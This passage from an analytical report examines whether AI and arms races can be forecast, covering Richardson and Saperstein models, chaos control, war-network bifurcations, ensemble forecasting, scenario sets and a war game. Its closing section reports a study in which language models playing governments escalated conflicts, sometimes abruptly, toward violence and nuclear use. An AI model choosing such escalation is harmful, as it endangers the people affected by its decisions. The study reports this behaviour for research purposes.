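The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous choice. In the fullest regression, based on 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. That would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. A player's own previous choice added little to the prediction, but players who chose Unsafe in the first round were more likely to do so later.

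The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step of deficit raised them correspondingly. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is reversed, with a larger lead making another Unsafe choice slightly more likely. The researchers also warn that a player's choices depend on the whole history of the game, so none of these figures isolates the effect of one round on the next.

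Still, this experiment bears on chaos more directly than anything in the formal models. Chaos in Saperstein's map depends on a side that cuts its effort sharply as its rival's effort increases. The players tended to do the reverse, choosing speed when their rivals did. That is some evidence for the rising half of the curve, but the experiment provides little evidence about the falling half. Players had only two options, and nobody could fall more than four and a half steps behind in nine rounds, so no player was ever in the position of a company whose investors have given up on it.

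To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Two are Always Safe and Always Unsafe. The other two open with either Safe or Unsafe, then copy the rival's previous choice in each later round. In a simulated population, individuals tend to imitate strategies that earn more and occasionally switch strategies at random. When imitation depends strongly on earnings, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, the copier that opens with Unsafe at 60%, and the copier that opens with Safe at 90%.

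The best-fitting version is much noisier. If another strategy earns 10 more than their own, a person in this version switches to it with a probability of 52.5%, barely above chance. The model reproduces the general pattern across the three groups, but in it the incentives that were supposed to explain the behaviour have very little effect.

This model can't be chaotic, either within a pair of players or across the population. Two players with two options and a memory of one round can be in only four situations, so any fixed rule must start repeating itself within four rounds. For example, two copiers who open with Safe stay Safe, two who open with Unsafe stay Unsafe, and a mixed pair swap choices every round. In the population, the model yields long-run shares for each strategy, and random switching eventually erases the effect of the starting mix, which is close to the opposite of sensitive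 dependence.

| Model | Players | What changes over time | Result | Sensitivity tests | Can it be chaotic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016 | Teams racing to build AI | Nothing: each team decides once | Narrow leads and enmity reduce safety | Compares levels of enmity and information and numbers of teams | No, it has no time in it |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | Nothing: each state decides once | A moratorium is stable if losing control would cost enough | Varies the capability gap, winner's advantage and uncertainty | No, it has no time in it |
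| Sytsma | Two economic blocs | Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, sometimes also capital | Gaps close or grow exponentially | 4,000 random parameter sets; changes of 20% | No; it would need a follower who pushes back in rare, rigid steps |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms | Two capabilities and a safety threshold | Racing, pacing or either, depending on risk; lags make pacing harder | Shows how safety speed, risk and patience move the result | Not under its racing and pacing strategies; history-dependent strategies are open |
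| Nagaraj and Lee | A cyber attacker and a defender | Both sides' capabilities | The attacker's advantage in the worst events compounds | Numbers are illustrative | Not if only the two capabilities interact, continuously and without chance |
| Fernández Domingos and Han, evolutionary model | Pairs drawn from a population | The share of people using each strategy | Higher private risk favours copiers who open with Safe | Varies the strength of imitation and the rate of random switching | No, random switching erases the starting point |

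## Can a model predict the kind of outcome when it cannot predict the path?

Most published AI race models can't become chaotic, but real rivals may respond to each other in ways those models leave out. Saperstein hoped that even when chaos is possible, a model could show governments where it begins and so help them avoid it. He made this argument in a 1986 article and in a 1997 chapter of Alberts and Czerwinski's *Complexity, Global Politics, and National Security*, where he calls the ability "to predict unpredictability" a very useful tool for policy makers.

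### Staying below the critical value

A forecast helps policy makers choose between actions if the range of possible futures stays about as narrow as their uncertainty about the present. If the range spreads over everything that could happen, they have no grounds for preferring one action to another.

Saperstein compares the boundary between these conditions to the onset of turbulence. Air flows over a wing in smooth layers at low speeds and breaks into eddies at high ones, which wastes energy and makes the aircraft harder to control. Nobody can forecast the individual eddies, but engineers can forecast whether there will be any. They use the Reynolds number, which is the air's speed times its density times the size of the wing, divided by the air's viscosity. For a given wing, the flow stays smooth below some critical value, so the designer needs to know only that value and how it changes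 with the design.

The counterpart of turbulence in relations between states is what political scientists call crisis instability, in which a small disturbance can transform the whole system. The murder of two people in the Balkans in 1914 led to a war across Europe, while the murder of hundreds or thousands there in the 1990s left most of the world untouched. Saperstein attributes the difference to the condition of the system, and suggests that European leaders might have avoided the 1914 war if they had recognised that their railway timetables for mobilising troops were a source of instability.

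The comparison has a weakness because engineers can measure speed, size, density and viscosity separately before the aircraft flies, and can find the critical value in a wind tunnel. The parameter a in Saperstein's map has to be estimated from the same budgets it is supposed to explain. Nobody can run a trial arms race either, and Saperstein acknowledges in his chapter that a world with weapons of mass destruction has no test pilots.

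Turbulence doesn't always begin at a single Reynolds number. When Osborne Reynolds studied water in pipes in 1883, the flow could turn turbulent at about 2,000, but he kept it smooth up to about 13,000 by letting the water in very gently. Between those values, whether the flow turns turbulent depends on the size of the disturbance. Some models of war and peace also have a range of conditions in which the size of a disturbance determines the outcome.

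### Missile mixes and third rivals

In Saperstein and Mayer-Kress's missile defence model, each superpower sets its numbers of offensive and defensive weapons in response to the other's. The two researchers added a small disturbance to different starting mixes of weapons and computed whether it grew. It stayed small for some mixes and grew rapidly for others, which Saperstein advised planners to avoid. Officials can use this advice without knowing when the next crisis will come, because governments choose the mix.

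*The "Long Peace"* (Saperstein, 1991) tested a common explanation of why the superpowers never fought each other. It is the source of the result mentioned earlier, that three rivals are stable over a smaller range of conditions than two.

Richardson's linear equations show how a third rival can have this effect. Suppose that n equal rivals each respond with strength k to every other rival and restrain themselves with strength a. If all of them are one dollar above the balance, the others push each rival's spending up at a rate of (n − 1)k and cost pulls it down at a rate of a. The race therefore settles only if

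a > (n − 1)k

With a = 0.5, k must be below 0.5 for two rivals, 0.25 for three and 0.125 for five. The stable case from the start of this report, with k = 0.3, would become a runaway race growing at about 10% a year if a third equal rival joined. (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, give the condition for three rivals as a > k, but their own matrix implies a > 2k, and the example they plot as stable lies exactly on the boundary.)

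The result assumes that each rival's responses to all its competitors add up. If each rival responds only to its strongest competitor, the condition is a > k for any number of rivals. An AI developer with four competitors may not spend four times as much on keeping up as a developer with one.

A third party can also calm a race. Beckmann and colleagues add a peacekeeper whose involvement rises as two rivals arm and pushes their arms levels back down. With the parameter values they chose, the two rivals alone would arm without limit, but with the peacekeeper they build up and cut back in regular cycles. If the peacekeeper's involvement fades slightly faster when nobody provokes it, the cycles shrink and the race settles. A regulator that tightened its rules whenever two AI companies sped up would play the same role.

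To connect stability to war, Saperstein postulates in his 1994 paper that a larger range of stability means a less war-prone world. He describes his models as not empirically founded. The postulate holds only if real arms races are spread over the whole range. In the linear example, the number of rivals affects stability only when k is between 0.25 and 0.5. If every real k were 0.1, both worlds would be stable.

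He used the same approach to conclude that democracies are less prone to war than oligarchies, and that shifting alliances are easier to stabilise than a world in which each state arms for itself. He notes that these findings agree with conventional political analysis, but this is modest support because political scientists disagree. Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that a world of several powers is more stable than a world of two.

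### Steering a race that nobody can forecast

The chaotic race model of Feichtinger and colleagues can be used to forecast the kind of outcome from very little data. Complicated behaviour arises only if neither nation has an absolute advantage, that is, a lead in both its level of armament and its capacity to keep paying for arms. Someone who knew that one AI developer led its rival in both capability and funds could therefore rule out chaos in this model without estimating any parameter. The finding comes from analysing behaviour near particular states, such as balance points, so it is less informative about races far from them.

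They then steadied the chaotic race with a method that the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published in 1990. A chaotic path keeps passing near states where it would stay if it landed on them exactly. The method is to wait until a very small change in a parameter will put the path on such a state, make that change, and repeat the correction whenever the path starts to drift away.

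In Saperstein's map, two equal rivals with a = 0.95 have a balance at 73.7%, but it is unstable, and a race in which both start at 20% never settles there by itself. From step ten onwards, spending goes 28%, 76%, 70%, 80%, 60%, 91%, 30%. If both governments instead lower a to 0.923 at step ten only, spending lands on 73.7% at step eleven and stays there as long as they correct small deviations. To cancel a deviation of one percentage point, they must change a by about 0.023.

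Their measurements don't have to be perfect. If each measurement is off by half a point, spending misses the balance by about 0.9 points at the next step, because the slope of the curve at the balance is −1.8. The following correction removes that miss and introduces a new one of similar size, so spending stays within about a point of the balance indefinitely. The same half-point error would make a forecast of the uncontrolled path useless after about ten steps, but steering needs a good forecast only one step ahead, made again at every step.

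Holyst, Hagel and colleagues (1996), in *How to control a chaotic economy?*, used the method to stabilize a chaotic model of two competing firms with unequal investment strategies, a setting closer to a race between AI companies. Pentek, Kadtke and colleagues (1997), in *Control Mechanisms for a Nonlinear Model of International Relations*, applied it to a model of four nations in two alliances. In their example, one nation's military capability kept swinging until they adjusted the strength of its tie to an ally. The adjustments were very small after the first step.

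Pentek and colleagues call their method short-term crisis management and warn that it may fail after some time because the model can become invalid. They also assume that the government knows the equations and most of the coefficients. They note that their control methods can destabilise an arms race as well as stabilise it, so a state that wanted to unsettle its rival could in principle exploit the same sensitivity as a peacemaker.

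Steering the race therefore depends on conditions that have little to do with chaos. Two AI companies that couldn't forecast each other's spending two years ahead might still keep to a common pace by adjusting their efforts every quarter. They would need to see each other's current effort, be able to change their own quickly, and both want the race to settle.

### When the regime is itself uncertain

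A government can keep clear of a critical value only if it knows roughly where it stands. Suppose an analyst studying equal rivals in Saperstein's map knows only that a lies between 0.6 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. The thresholds between the regimes then give these chances:

| Regime | Values of a | Chance | Long-run spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at one level | 0.600 to 0.750 | 50% | Between 58% and 67% |
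| Alternates between two levels | 0.750 to 0.862 | 37.5% | Between 44% and 85% |
| Cycles of 4, 8, 16 steps and so on | 0.862 to 0.892 | 10% | Between 34% and 89% |
| Chaos, with windows of regular cycles | 0.892 to 0.900 | 2.5% | Between 32% and 90% |

So the forecast of the regime has become a probability too, and one race can't show whether that probability was right. The probability also depends on the range assumed for a. If a lies between 0.8 and 1, the race has no chance of settling, and there is a 54% chance that a falls in the chaotic range. Estimates of a are easily this uncertain. In the earlier example from the 1930s, an error of two percentage points in a rival's budget moved a from 0.65 to 0.895, most of the way across the table.

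The same caution applies to larger simulations. Beckmann and colleagues extended the Richardson model so that each of three parties could feel differently about each of the others, and drew the parameters at random. In a typical set of 100 runs, 13 settled. That figure depends on the ranges they drew from, and nobody knows whether real conflicts are spread evenly across those ranges.

An analyst who doesn't know the regime can still put limits on long-run spending. For every value of a between 0.6 and 0.9, it stays between 32% and 90% of resources, so the rivals will neither disarm nor spend everything on weapons. Misjudging which side of a threshold the race is on may not matter much either. At a = 0.751, spending alternates forever between about 65% and 69%, which anyone working from real budget figures would probably call settled.

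### When peace and war are both stable

In other models, a small change has a large effect on the system. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network dynamical system* (Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay, 2022) describes relations among states as a network of ties, positive for cooperation and negative for conflict. Two forces act on each tie. One pulls it back to the level normal for that pair of states. The other, structural balance, pushes states towards the friends of their friends and the enemies of their enemies, and this push levels off once ties become very strong.

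For two equal blocs, the model reduces to a single equation:

dx/dt = −β(x − μ) + L·tanh(αNx²/L)

Here x is the strength of both friendship within each bloc and hostility between the blocs. Its normal level is μ, and β is how strongly x is pulled back to that level. N is the number of states, α is how sensitive each state is to the others' friendships and enmities, and L is the most that structural balance can contribute. As its input grows from zero, tanh rises steadily at first and then flattens toward one.

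With β = 1, μ = 0.5, L = 6, N = 10 and α = 0.03, x stops changing at three levels, about 0.6, 2.9 and 6.3. The lowest is peace and the highest is war, and both are stable. The middle one is unstable and is a basin boundary, which separates starting points that lead to peace from those that lead to war. A crisis that pushes x to 2.8 dies down, whereas one that pushes it to 3.1 ends in general war.

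In a simulation with many different ties, Morrison and colleagues found that only peace was stable when α was below 0.018, and only war when it was above 0.053. Between those values, both were stable. When they doubled α from 0.05 to 0.1 in a network at peace, war broke out. Returning α to 0.05 didn't end the war, and peace came back only after they cut α to 0.01. They suggest that α could rise when the gap narrows between a dominant power and a challenger, or when technology seems to favour attack over defence. If an AI advance raised α and later defences returned it to its earlier level, the model implies that the conflict could continue.

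A forecaster who knew that α was exactly 0.05 would still need to know whether the system was at peace or at war and how large the next shock would be. But as in the Richardson race with goodwill, measurement errors matter only near the boundary.

In some nonlinear systems, the boundary between starting points that lead to different outcomes is so folded that such points lie close together over large areas. Halving the share of starting points whose outcome is in doubt might then take measurements a thousand times more accurate, whereas with a smooth boundary it only takes halving the measurement error. In the two-bloc equation the boundary is a single point, so a forecaster can reduce the doubt by measuring more accurately.

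Morrison and colleagues applied the model to the five European great powers of 1913, scoring each pair's alliances, rivalries and disputes. The leading eigenvalue of the table of scores, which here measures how sharply the powers split into two camps, was 6.01. The threshold for war is β/(4α), or 8.33 with β = 1 and α = 0.03, so a shock of size 2.32 in the most dangerous pattern was enough to reach it. That pattern drew Germany and Austria-Hungary together, did the same for France and Russia, and set the two pairs against each other. Britain had little effect, and the model ended with the same sides that fought the war.

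Getting the sides right is some evidence for the model, but the size of the shock isn't, because α was set rather than estimated. With α = 0.025, the shock needed to upset the peace would be 4.0. With α = 0.04 it would be 0.24, and above about 0.042 the peace would not be stable. An analyst in 1913 with the same scores but no independent estimate of α couldn't have said whether Europe was safe from minor crises.

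Recovery times may offer a way round this, because an analyst could watch them without knowing the equations. Close to a tipping point of this kind, a system recovers more slowly from small shocks, and the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold. Morrison and colleagues looked for this slowdown in the four decades before the First World War by measuring how quickly relations returned to normal after each militarised dispute. The recovery rates varied widely and didn't fall consistently as the war approached. The researchers think data on all the European states might give a better test.

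### Do different models agree?

When nobody can be sure which model is right, one way to judge a regime claim is to check whether it holds across different models. The biologist Richard Levins proposed this in 1966 for models of animal populations, all of which simplify heavily, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher Michael Weisberg set out the steps of this method, known as robustness analysis, in 2006. The modeller finds a result that several models share, looks for the common structure that produces it, and concludes that the result holds wherever that structure is present. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves little if none of them is close to the truth or if they all share the same mistake.

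Two variants from Beckmann and colleagues can be used to test Richardson's condition that restraint must outweigh fear, ab > kl, for a race to settle. In one, each side responds to the growth of its rival's effort instead of its level. The race then settles whenever kl is below one, regardless of the restraint parameters a and b. In the other, each side's response to its rival has a ceiling, so effort can't grow without limit. More self-restraint therefore doesn't always calm a race, but weaker responses do calm it in these variants and in Saperstein's map.

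Weaker responses don't help in models where the rivals make choices. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms keep to a deal on pacing because a rival would respond strongly to cheating. With the earlier round numbers and a disaster risk of 7% a year, pacing is worth 4 years of current profits to each firm. Racing is worth about 4.5 against a rival that never responds, so a firm would cheat, but only 3.7 against a rival that races in return, so it wouldn't.

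The models also disagree about whether chaos needs evenly matched rivals. Feichtinger and colleagues found that it needs rivals without a clear leader, but in the economists' model of a contest for a prize, evenly matched rivals settle almost at once and chaos needs a large mismatch. The claim that more rivals make a race more dangerous has more support. Saperstein's model and Richardson's equations both point that way, as does the network model, whose threshold for war falls as the number of states grows. The calculations for Richardson's equations and the network both add up influences from every other state, so their agreement is not fully independent evidence. But *Racing to the Precipice* works differently, and it also found that extra teams can increase the danger.

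The claim that passes best concerns delay.

| Claim | Models that support it | Exceptions | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late responses make a race harder to settle | Faria and Martynyuk; Tomochi and Kono; growth revised in steps; *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No effect if restraint doesn't depend on late information | Yes, when the restraint itself arrives late |
| Weaker responses calm a race | Richardson; Beckmann and colleagues' variants; Saperstein's map | Pacing deals that rest on the threat of a response | Only where rivals react automatically |
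| More rivals make a race more dangerous | Saperstein; Richardson; Morrison and colleagues; *Racing to the Precipice* | Rivals who watch only the leader; a peacekeeper | Only if newcomers add to the pressure |
| Evenly matched races are the chaotic ones | Feichtinger and colleagues | The contest for a prize | No |

In both models, a race is harder to settle when the restraint on it depends on old information. In the Richardson races, a delay does harm only when it affects a side's response to its own costs. In the pacing game, secrecy does harm only while the threat of a rival's response restrains the firms. For AI companies, this is a reason to favour measures that shorten the lag, but we can't tell from this whether the race will settle.

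Orzack and Sober's objection still applies, because the models share assumptions that may be wrong. In all the Richardson-type models, the accumulated level of hostility or arms influences what the two sides do next. Beckmann and colleagues tested this on daily records of the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and the years around it. Each side's daily escalation helped to predict the other's, but a side's accumulated hostility didn't help to predict its own next moves. They regard this as evidence against using the equations to model fighting, but leave open their use for arms races.

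A model can predict only the kinds of outcome its equations allow. According to Physics World, Richardson thought an arms race could end only in bankruptcy or war, but nations sometimes go to the brink and pull back. Saperstein limits his method to a fixed set of participants. For competitions in which states form and dissolve, his chapter suggests flexible officials and varied plans but offers no tool comparable to the critical value. AI developers come and go much faster than states, so a regime forecast for today's companies may no longer hold once a company leaves or joins the race.

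## What do ensembles and scenario ranges still deliver?

A forecaster who can't predict which path an arms race will take can still count how often each outcome occurs across the possible paths. Weather services have done this since the early 1990s with ensemble forecasts, which run a model many times from slightly different starting points or parameters and treat the results as a range or a probability.

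A weather service estimates the present state of the atmosphere from satellites, balloons and ground stations. The estimate is always a little wrong, so the service makes several dozen versions of it, all consistent with the observations, and runs its model forward from each one. If rain falls on Tuesday in 35 of 50 runs, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain. The service can later check its percentages against the weather, because it should have rained on about 70% of the days that had a 70% forecast.

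The spread of the runs is useful too, because a single run can't show how uncertain its forecast is. On some days the runs stay close together for a week, and on others they fan out after three days.

### Fanning out in a chaotic race

The same procedure works on Saperstein's map for equal rivals with a = 1. Suppose analysts know only that each side now spends between 19.5% and 20.5% of its resources on arms, with every value in that range equally likely.

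| Step | Lowest and highest share among the runs | Chance that a side spends more than 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% to 20.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% to 65% | 0% |
| 2 | 91% to 93% | 100% |
| 3 | 24% to 34% | 0% |
| 4 | 74% to 89% | 0% |
| 5 | 39% to 77% | 0% |
| 6 | 71% to 100% | 69% |
| 7 | 0% to 83% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% to 100% | 20% |

The Lyapunov exponent determines how quickly the runs diverge. A forecast of the exact share is useless by about step five, but the probabilities stay informative for longer. For example, a very high level is likely at step six and impossible at step seven.

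From step eight onwards, the chance of spending more than 90% stays close to 20%, because the ensemble has reached the map's long-run distribution. That distribution is the fraction of time a race spends at each level over many steps. The angles that gave the exact Lyapunov exponent also give this distribution. After enough steps of doubling the angle and folding it back, a run is equally likely to be at any angle between 0 and 90 degrees. The share is above 90% when the angle is above 71.6 degrees, a range that covers 18.4 of the 90 degrees, or 20.5%.

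By the same calculation, a side spends less than 10% of its resources 20.5% of the time, and between 45% and 55% only about 6% of the time. If all levels were equally likely, the chance of spending above 90% would be 10%, about half the true figure of 20.5%. A defence ministry could use that 20.5% to decide how much spare capacity to keep for a rival's extreme years without knowing when they will come. It would also know that a share above 90% is always followed by one below 36%.

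So if the equation is right, a forecaster can still estimate probabilities even though chaos makes the path unpredictable. But the 20% depends on the equation. With a = 0.9, no side ever spends more than 90% of its resources, and spending exceeds 90% of that maximum in roughly four steps out of ten. With a = 0.958, the race repeats a three-step cycle, and spending exceeds 90% of its maximum in one step out of three. A forecaster who is unsure of a can vary both a and the starting share between runs, which will widen the forecast to cover these cases, but every run will still use a parabola.

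### When the equation is slightly wrong

The strongest objection to ensembles is that they don't allow for structural model error, which is error in the equations themselves rather than in the numbers put into them. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) make this case in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, using the same parabola that describes equal rivals at a = 1.

In their fable, an all-knowing demon sets two apprentices to forecast the fish in a pond. The senior apprentice has the true equation but can't count the fish exactly. The freshman has the same imperfect count and uses the parabola, which is very nearly the true equation. If f is the parabola's value for the next step, the true value works out as

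f − 0.02·f·(1 − f)

The two models never differ by more than half a percentage point in one step. Both apprentices start with the same ensemble of 1,024 points and run it forward. Their forecasts overlap well after two and four steps but hardly overlap after eight, so the freshman gives high probabilities to things that don't happen and low probabilities to things that do. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test from 2,048 starting distributions. At step eight, the freshman's probabilities were in line with the senior's in only about a quarter of them, and in almost half they were as badly wrong as in the first test.

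Then the freshman opens a casino that takes bets on the fish population four steps ahead, when the two forecasts still look alike. The casino sets its odds from the freshman's probabilities. Nine gamblers with £1,000 each follow simple betting rules and know nothing the house doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven have at least ten times their money. When Frigg and colleagues ran 2,048 such casinos with £1 million of capital each, most went bust within a few rounds and the last failed after 40.

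Suppose the arms race actually follows the near copy, and both sides start by spending exactly 20% of their resources. At step eight they spend 93%, but the parabola predicts 40% from the same start, so the error comes entirely from using the wrong equation.

Suppose analysts had measured the starting share to between 19.99% and 20.01%. Their ensemble of parabola runs would put step eight between 37% and 43%, a narrow range that misses the true share. If they knew the start only to between 19.5% and 20.5%, their ensemble would be the one in the table above, and its range would contain the true share at every step. Better data makes the forecast worse here because the ensemble allows only for measurement error. The equation adds its own error at each step, and chaos doubles that error just as it doubles an error in the starting point. When the equation's error is the larger of the two, an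 ensemble that allows only for measurement error is too narrow.

### Is the problem general?

Frigg and colleagues conclude that even the slightest structural error compromises a nonlinear model's ability to give probabilities fit for decisions. To show that their pond example isn't unusual, they appeal to structural stability. A system is structurally stable if its paths change only a little when its equation changes a little. Systems with many variables don't in general have this property, so Frigg and colleagues argue that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model should first show that the model has it. They give what they call a plausibility argument that lacking the property leads to bad probabilities, and know of no rigorous proof.

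Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) dispute that link in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*. The title refers to the "hawkmoth effect", a name for the damage that small errors in equations do, by analogy with the butterfly effect. A system can lack structural stability because a single neighbouring equation behaves differently in kind, so the lack of it doesn't show how many neighbours do so or how far their forecasts stray. Astronomers predict the solar system very well even though it lacks structural stability. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg also think the definition doesn't apply to the parabola, which can't be run backwards because shares of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

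They also reject the claim that the freshman's equation is close to the true one. They prove that any change to the equation, if scaled down enough, keeps the one-step error as small as you wish. So the equations that count as close include some that soon diverge from the original and others that never do. Frigg and colleagues would have to show that modellers' typical mistakes cause this divergence.

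This last reply is weaker for a chaotic race than for models in general. Almost any lasting difference between two chaotic maps adds a small error at every step, which the map then amplifies. Changing a from 1 to 0.999 was enough to separate two races completely by step fifteen. But the reply is still right that the damage comes from the particular system and its errors, and that no theorem rules out nonlinear models as a class.

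The two sides disagree less about weather than they seem to. Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error is the main source of growing error in weather forecasts. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in 2012, the ensemble of the European weather centre (ECMWF) predicted landfall near New York very accurately, while the ensemble of the American centre (NCEP) predicted that the storm would head out to sea. Both had dozens of runs, and the difference between the models mattered more than the uncertainty about the storm's starting state. Anyone who relied on the American ensemble alone would have taken the agreement among its runs as a sign that the coast was safe. Still, modellers find that most small changes to a weather or climate model don't produce large changes in its results, and Nabergall and colleagues conclude that the evidence must be assessed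 case by case.

According to a draft paper by Nabergall and colleagues, Winsberg and Goodwin argued in 2015, in an earlier reply that doesn't dispute the mathematics, that climate projections don't depend on the starting state. On their account, the projections estimate how average conditions will change under a given scenario of, for example, emissions, so the drift between two ensembles over a few steps doesn't matter. The pond example gives this some support, because by steps 16 and 32 the two apprentices' forecasts have both reached their long-run distributions and look alike again. Frigg and colleagues reply that similar equations need not have similar long-run distributions, and that a changing system such as the climate may not have one at all. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) maintained that the criticisms by Winsberg and his various co-authors fail.

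### What the dispute means for race models

Nabergall and colleagues have the stronger general argument, but it offers little support for race models. Judging case by case works for the weather because forecasters can check thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has a comparable record for a race model.

Structural errors in arms race models are also far larger than half a point. If each side moves less than two thirds of the way towards its new share each year, the race settles even at a = 1. Every run of this modified map ends that way, but none would in an ensemble of a million runs of the original. Adding runs to either ensemble doesn't help, because the maps differ in how quickly governments change their budgets.

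Winsberg and Goodwin's defence of climate projections doesn't apply well to arms race models either. Climate models rest on physical laws and a long record of observations, whereas the response curve in a race model is a guess about politics. The long-run distribution also requires many rounds under fixed rules, but a decade has only ten yearly budgets, and companies can enter, merge or leave in that time.

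One remedy is to run several different models and weight each by how likely it is to be right. Frigg and colleagues doubt that this can work in principle, since nobody can define the set of all possible models or say how to spread probability over it. In practice, pooling the American and European ensembles would have been better than using the American one alone, because the pooled forecast would still have shown that landfall was possible. Pooling arms race models would likewise show how far they disagree, though the weights would be as much a guess as the equations.

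The casino also suggests a modest safeguard. The freshman loses most on events with tiny probabilities in the model, so Frigg and colleagues had him treat no event as less likely than some minimum. Only two gamblers still won money with a 5% minimum, one with 10%, and none with 20%. In return, the house must offer worse odds on everything unlikely. An official using a race model could likewise plan as if every serious kind of escalation had at least, say, a 10% chance, even if the model runs gave a lower figure.

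### Scenarios chosen from 512 combinations

Much of the practical work on AI futures does not assign probabilities. A scenario range is a set of distinct, internally consistent futures that planners use to test their plans. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is a detailed example. It has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI research done by AI leads to rapid progress, and in whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development.

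The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. These include whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether the United States leads China by less than a year, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding safety agreement. The team treated each factor as a yes or no, which gives 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. Twenty outside experts commented on drafts. The team chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously.

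The range of scenarios in such a set reflects what its makers could imagine and thought worth showing to policymakers. Two of the ten endings involve an arms race, but that share is not evidence for or against a 20% chance of one.

One of the team's filters removes 128 of the 512 combinations. It rules out any arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, on the grounds that AI would probably not become a national security priority without it. But governments can race because they fear what a technology might become, as the 2024 recommendation of a Manhattan Project for AGI suggests, and the set leaves out escalation driven by fear alone. The team also dropped futures in which powerful models are freely available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says these futures are not unlikely, but it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable and concentrate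 on those that call for policy.

Feedback from outside experts improved the treatment of escalation. The first draft assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. The experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long, polarised standoff, and the final Arms Race scenario has one ending of each kind. In the team's estimates, the automation of AI research follows the same course in Arms Race and Diplomacy until 2027, so before then no one could tell from that measure alone which scenario was under way.

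Scenarios also go out of date. The team stopped adding material in April 2025. In the Plateau scenario, progress at the frontier has levelled off by late 2026, which has not happened.

### Forty-three games

A second way to generate a range of scenarios is to have people play the race as a game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form teams, typically two states and two technology companies. Each turn, a team allocates its research effort and chooses two actions of any kind, which it may keep secret. All teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose, and a facilitator then decides what happens.

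Some storylines recurred. Companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Teams tended to divide into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which teams usually achieved only when a government imposed it.

These results rely on almost no equations, which is an advantage because players can sign a treaty, nationalise a company or lie, and none of the race models allows all three. The spread of results shows what informed people do in these roles. At least 39 of the sessions included experts on AI or its governance.

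But the 43 sessions are not independent samples of possible futures. Three facilitators ran them all and decided matters such as whether an advanced system turned out to be safe. They also helped design the game, compared notes between sessions and wrote up the results, all of which they acknowledge as a source of bias. Like the parabola in an ensemble, their beliefs are common to every session, so a mistaken belief would skew all the sessions in the same direction. The records are also thin, with standard forms for only 17 sessions.

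Even if the sessions had been independent, 43 would be too few to estimate the chance of rare events well. An event with a 7% chance in any one session would be absent from all 43 about one time in twenty. The chance of a surprise attack might therefore be far from negligible even if no team ever tried one.

### Crises played by language models

Researchers can run far more sessions if software plays all the parts. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had large language models act as the governments of eight invented nations. In each run, one model played all eight nations and a separate one described the consequences. Each run had 14 turns, and in each turn every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The team ran each combination of five language models and three opening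 situations ten times, for 150 runs in all.

Rivera and colleagues gave each action a score: −2 for calming things down, 0 for business as usual, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The average scores per nation were as follows.

| Language model | No opening crisis | Opening invasion | Opening cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
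| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 20.0 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm. In every combination, military capacity tended to rise, although the nations could have disarmed. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the jumps were hard to predict even from the transcripts.

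The ten runs of each combination began from the same situation and differed because a language model picks its words partly at random, so those jumps are not evidence of chaos. In a chaotic system, fixed rules amplify tiny differences in the situation, and the experiment wasn't designed to test for that.

In the table, starting with an invasion instead of no crisis changed the average score by at most about two points, while changing the language model changed it by up to 16. An ensemble of a thousand GPT-4 runs would have given a very precise average without showing that GPT-3.5's average was twice as high. The choice of language model matters here as the choice of weather model did in forecasts of Sandy.

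The spread therefore measures how particular language models respond to a particular set of instructions. The models date from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems and even weaker evidence about ministers, who tend to be more cautious in comparable exercises. Rivera and colleagues call their study an illustrative proof of concept. Actions in the study also take effect immediately, so it omits the lags that make a race harder to stabilize in several of the equations.

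### Choosing a plan for several futures

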